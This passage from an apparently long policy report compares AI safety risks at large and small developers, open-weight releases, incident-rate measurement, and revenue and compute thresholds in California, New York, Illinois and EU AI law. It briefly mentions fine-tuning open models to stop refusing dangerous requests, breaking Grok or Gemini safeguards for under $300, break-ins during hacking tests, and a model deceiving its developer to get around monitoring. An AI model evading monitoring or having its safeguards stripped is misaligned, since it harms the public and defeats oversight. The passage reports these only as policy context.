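Some harm at smaller companies also appears in larger companies' records. The index includes lawsuits over Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, in Google DeepMind's record because Google had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders. The lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to deaths and self-harm. A court may have good reasons to hold both companies responsible, but a comparison by size needs to record which company the failure happened at.

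### Releases that nobody can take back

The incidents above involved models that their developers could still control. Anthropic also still controlled Fable 5 when the US Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension, days after its release in June. Such an order can work when customers reach a model through its developer's service. If Anthropic had published the weights, people around the world would have had copies on their computers before the order arrived.

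A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do nearly all its safety work before release, because it can't make anyone install a later fix. Other people can also fine-tune the released model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, so the risk depends mostly on what the model is able to do.

The best open-weight models are only a little less capable than the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Open-weight release is a risk from large developers too, since Amazon is one of the world's largest companies, but it allows a small developer to cause harm far out of proportion to its size.

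The gap may be wider for dangerous abilities. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits for them. If the gap remains the same, anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities by about January 2027. The delay gives software companies only a little time to fix the flaws that closed models find.

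Closed models don't fully protect the public either. An attacker who can break the safeguards on Grok or Gemini for less than $300 may have little need to wait for an open-weight model. Because these models are closed, though, Google and SpaceXAI can repair their safeguards, watch for suspicious requests and block accounts.

When a release can't be reversed, the average developer's care can matter less than that of the most careless one. Suppose 50 developers each publish the weights of one powerful model. Forty-nine of the models each have a 0.1% chance of giving people a catastrophic ability, and the last, which its developer barely tests, has a 20% chance. The table shows how much different improvements would help if these risks are independent.

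| Change | Chance of at least one catastrophic release |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The 49 careful developers halve their risk | 22% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 14% |
| The careless developer becomes as careful as the rest | 5% |

The average risk per developer is only about 0.5% before any improvement, so this market would look fairly safe if judged by the average. A survey showing that most small developers are careful would not be very reassuring unless it also identified the exceptions.

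This argument applies only to developers whose models are powerful enough to be dangerous. More small developers could reach that level as the open-weight models they build on improve.

### What a real comparison would need

The most useful missing figure is the number of serious incidents per unit of use. Developers would need to agree on what counts as an incident and on what to divide by, and the choice of divisor can change the rate greatly. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,000 hacking tests, or about one in 47,000, and four in the 481 million records of its wider search, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included huge numbers of records from activities with little chance of causing a break-in.

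A fair comparison of large and small developers would need a separate incident rate for each kind of activity, such as incidents per run for hacking tests, per hour of work for agents with internet access, and per million conversations for chatbots. Each developer would also have to say how thoroughly it had searched for incidents, since one that searched 1% of its records would probably find far fewer than one that searched them all. Independent auditors could check a random sample of records from developers of every size.

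Usage rates would work less well for open-weight models, because their developers can't see how other people use them. Researchers could instead test each model in the form an attacker would use, as Artificial Analysis does, and repeat the test on the model's most popular adaptations. They would also need to record what the developer tested before publishing the weights, to distinguish the effects of the developer's care from those of the model's openness.

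A single small developer would have too few incidents to give a reliable rate, but hundreds of them together might have enough. If 500 small developers each carried out 1,000 hacking tests a year at the rate Anthropic found, they would have about 11 break-ins a year in total. If their tests were three times as likely to lead to a break-in, they would have about 32, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers could then compare developers of different sizes within the same country, age group and release policy, much as RAND compared workplaces within the same industry.

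## Size thresholds in AI law

A fair comparison of large and small developers would need incident reports from both, but AI laws require much less of small developers. Most of these laws classify developers using a compute threshold and a size threshold based on revenue.

### Who the laws cover

Under California's SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, including both definitions. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets the same two thresholds.

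An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Every frontier developer has some light duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model on release, such as its intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or evading control.

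A large frontier developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 largely matches the other two laws but adds a yearly independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

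The EU's AI Act sets no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models mainly have to document them, and the Act waives much of that work for open-weight models under free licences. Small firms get simpler paperwork and other help, but they are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

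| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Law largely tracks the other two states | 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Revenue line for stricter duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate models |
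| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

The Illinois fines and dates come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. A developer that first qualifies as large after 2027 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies to it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

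At its October 2026 rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in less than seven minutes, so the American fines are tiny for a company like it. The European maximum for Anthropic would be about $2.4 billion, and the European penalties are also much harsher on small firms. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a start-up with €10 million in turnover could be fined €15 million, even though 3% of its turnover is only €300,000. As adopted in 2024, the Act gives small firms the lower of the two caps for most other breaches, but not for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

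### Duties without fines

California's and New York's laws impose duties on small frontier developers, but the clauses on fines name only large ones. A developer with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 10²⁷ operations, keep a serious incident secret and owe no fine under either law. Either state might be able to use another statute against it. In California, employees can also sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

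Even a large developer may have little to report. With one exception, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materializes. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 probably fell outside the definition.

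GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. California is due to start publishing yearly summaries of its incident reports in 2027. The summaries may contain little about large developers and almost nothing about small ones, since developers below the compute threshold don't have to report.

### Reasons for sparing small firms

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". An earlier version of the bill had a revenue threshold of $100 million and required audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reports that the bill's backers raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

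New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment replaced this threshold with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

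The fixed cost of compliance justifies some relief, but not a threshold as high as $500 million. A developer with $100 million in revenue would spend only 1% of it on a $1 million audit, so the original threshold would already have exempted the developers that would struggle to pay.

Legislators may also want to keep the market open to new developers, who give customers an alternative. In the study of 70 countries, banking crises were less common where it was easier to open a bank. Heavy legal duties from the first day might stop a start-up from challenging OpenAI or Anthropic.

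Neither reason depends on how dangerous the developer's model is. A model can be dangerous before it earns any revenue. In April 2025 investors reportedly valued the start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. A developer like that could hire leading researchers and rent enough chips to train a frontier model, but have only the light duties. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

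### Stopping just short of the line

French employers provide the best-known example of how firms respond to a size threshold. Once a firm had 50 employees, French law required it to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and follow stricter procedures for redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that more than twice as many had 49 employees as had 50.

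The three economists estimated that these duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of France's national income, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the burden. Part of the loss came from productive firms staying smaller than they otherwise would have. Firms that stopped at 49 employees also did not have to set up a safety committee, so the threshold increased the number of firms without one.

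Some of this bunching may come from misreporting. Later work by the economists Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu suggests that many firms near the threshold under-reported their staff instead of hiring fewer people.

AI developers have little reason to keep their revenue just below $500 million. If the extra duties above that threshold cost $3 million a year, a developer with $499 million in revenue wouldn't turn down a $50 million contract to avoid them, and if it is growing quickly, it will soon pass the threshold anyway.

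A compute threshold is much easier to stay under. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁶, which is 10% less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, about three weeks of progress would make up for the missing 10%. The developer could also under-report, since outsiders can't count the operations in a training run as easily as a French inspector can count the people in an office.

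### Silicon Valley Bank and a higher threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and more than $200 billion two years later. On March 9, 2023, its depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day.

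The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, put much of the blame on the bank's managers. They had invested deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and had removed hedges that would have protected the bank. Supervisors found many of the problems but were slow to make the bank fix them. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

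The higher threshold contributed too. By the review's estimate, under the old rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short two months later, so it would have had to change course or openly break the rules. Barr also concluded that the 2018 law, and the way the Federal Reserve carried it out, had made supervisors less assertive.

But the old rules might not have saved the bank. Depositors were trying to withdraw another $100 billion on the day it closed, far more than the missing liquid assets would have covered. The official stress tests at the time assumed falling interest rates, so they would probably have missed the bank's main weakness. The old threshold would have exposed some of the trouble earlier, but supervisors would still have had to act on it.

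Silicon Valley Bank was also growing fast, and it wouldn't have faced its first stress test under the new rules until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion. The state AI laws have a similar delay because they use the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028. AI developers could easily grow that quickly, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026.

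### Frontier models below the compute line

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some had used considerably fewer operations.

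backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires plans and release reports only for frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold would need neither, however capable it was.

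A fixed compute threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 3 × 10²⁴ in two. CNAS, an American security think tank, had earlier forecast that the cost of training a model of given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, partly because chips would also improve.

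DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the efficient system that surprised American companies in early 2025, falls well below both the European and American thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For V3, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

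Compute thresholds also have the opposite problem, because they cover more models as developers buy more chips. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. These forecasts may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other developers' computing power, as they did Anthropic's.

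Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would leave efficient, dangerous models even further below it. Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year, but it would drop some models while they were still dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safe when a rival trains a much bigger one.

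### The fight over 10²⁵

McCandlish said that Anthropic had regarded a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, the lower threshold would cover models of today's ability for only about 15 months longer than the old one.

He also argued that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Lowering the threshold alone might not have brought the break-in under SB 53, because it would still have had to meet the law's narrow definition of an incident.

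A draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote also sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his later argument that the leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold, and that the rule would give rich laboratories an advantage over smaller developers.

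Anthropic's disclosure came four days after that second argument and weakens it. If several frontier models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they exceed a 10²⁵ threshold by less than a factor of ten. McCandlish added that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds.

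Sacks still has a point about cost. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $14 million in computing, which many start-ups can raise. Anthropic could pay for extra audits with a few minutes' revenue, while such a start-up might have to employ one or two fewer researchers. His objection is strongest against a law that gives everyone above 10²⁵ the same duties, and much weaker if the threshold only determines whose models a regulator examines first.

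The disclosure also suggests that more companies could afford to train a frontier model, if $140 million of computing is enough. But a developer also pays for researchers and for many experiments before the final training run. A newcomer would save most of that expense only if someone leaked or published the methods.

Several proposed international agreements would monitor only large groups of chips, and backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough to train dangerous models. The reply on LessWrong is less pessimistic because the most dangerous abilities might still need more than 10²⁶ operations.

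### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical developers illustrate how the laws would apply. The first is a retailer with $20 billion in revenue. It uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose assistant, but the training is so inefficient that the assistant is no better than models anyone can download.

The second is a start-up with 40 employees and $20 million in revenue. It uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which cost about $42 million, and its model finds software flaws as well as the best closed models.

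The third is a firm of twelve people that downloads an open-weight model whose original developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it. The firm trains the model further on virology papers, using 10²² operations at a cost of about $14,000. This training also stops the model from refusing dangerous requests.

| Developer | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer with an ordinary model | All the duties of a large frontier developer | Duties for systemic risk, unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses none |
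| Start-up with a very capable model | None | Duties for systemic risk |
| Firm adapting an open-weight model | Probably none | Probably none of the duties for general-purpose models |

Under the American laws, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the 10²⁶ threshold, and the adapter used a ten-thousandth of that. This requirement matters because the definition of a frontier model, read alone, might cover anyone who modifies a model already over the threshold. That definition counts both the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

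New York's law clearly excludes companies that only use, host, or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Retraining a model isn't on that list, so a court might have to decide whether the law covers companies that do it.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Here that threshold would be 10²⁶ operations, so the adapter is again far below it. The adapter could still have other duties under the AI Act, depending on how it used the model.

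The American laws therefore put the heaviest duties on the least dangerous of the three. These cases are deliberately extreme. In 2026 most of the most capable models came from very rich companies, so the revenue threshold misclassified fewer companies than the table suggests. But it applies only to companies above the compute threshold, which can miss rich companies too. A company whose models each take 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train isn't a frontier developer in California or New York, even if it earns $50 billion a year.

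### Possible repairs

The table shows how five changes to the American laws would affect the invented developers.

| Change | Retailer | Start-up | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute line to 10²⁵ | Still has all the duties | Gains light duties | No change |
| Base duties on what a model can do | Loses most duties | Gains strict duties | Gains strict duties, if somebody tests the model |
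| Count more of a developer's backers as affiliates | No change | No change unless the compute line falls too | No change |
| Add more steps between light and strict duties | Still has the strictest | Gains moderate duties, if the steps start low enough | No change |
| Give every developer basic duties | No change | Gains basic duties | Gains basic duties |

Legal duties would fit the danger best if they depended on what a model can do, much as duties in chemical safety law depend on the quantity of a substance. Anthropic's draft bill uses a version of this. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable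 and Troubling*, criticises the draft as a poor starting point for negotiations. Anthropic replies that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law.

Regulators would need a way to measure ability. Ho and colleagues combine many tests into a single scale, which could let regulators compare models evaluated on different tests. But a high general score isn't the same as a dangerous ability. The virology firm's model might score no higher than the original.

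OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone would miss abilities gained at that stage.

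SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can predict whether they will cross a compute threshold, because they plan a training run before starting it. Outsiders have trouble verifying this, and they overestimated Anthropic's compute until the company corrected them. A capability threshold is harder to predict, because nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do, but it is easier to verify, because anyone with access can test the model afterwards.

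*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter that triggers notification and testing. The test results would then determine which precautions the developer must take. The EU already has part of this arrangement, since the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, although it must first know about the model.

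SB 53 and the RAISE Act add up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a large developer can't escape the stricter duties by putting its frontier model in a subsidiary. This affiliate rule doesn't reach a cloud company that finances a start-up without controlling it, or a large developer that licenses its model to a start-up.

A Michigan bill would use spending as the threshold instead. It would cover developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. That would cover a well-funded developer with no revenue, but not a start-up that had spent $42 million on computing and little on anything else.

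More steps between light and strict duties would help start-ups that are growing quickly. A developer might register at 10²⁵ operations, have a limited audit once it earned $50 million, and have a full one at $500 million. No single step would then cost enough to be worth avoiding. The lower steps would also need penalties, which small frontier developers currently escape. Fines set as a share of revenue would be affordable for a start-up but not trivial for Anthropic. An AI law could also cancel a small developer's exemption if its model had a dangerous ability, much as OSHA limits its exemption for small employers to low-hazard industries.

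California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and their effect on small developers would depend on what the baseline contained. A duty to report serious incidents costs a firm almost nothing if it has none to report, while independent testing at every stage could cost more than a small firm earns.

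Basic duties for all developers would be hard to enforce. Hugging Face had 1.86 million models when researchers mapped it in 2025, far too many for officials to read a form about each one. Honest firms would probably register, and their reports would fill some of the gaps in knowledge about small developers, but someone who wants to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and post the result anonymously would not register. Regulators can best address that danger before the original developer publishes the weights, when they can still require a single company to test what the model could do after other people retrain it.
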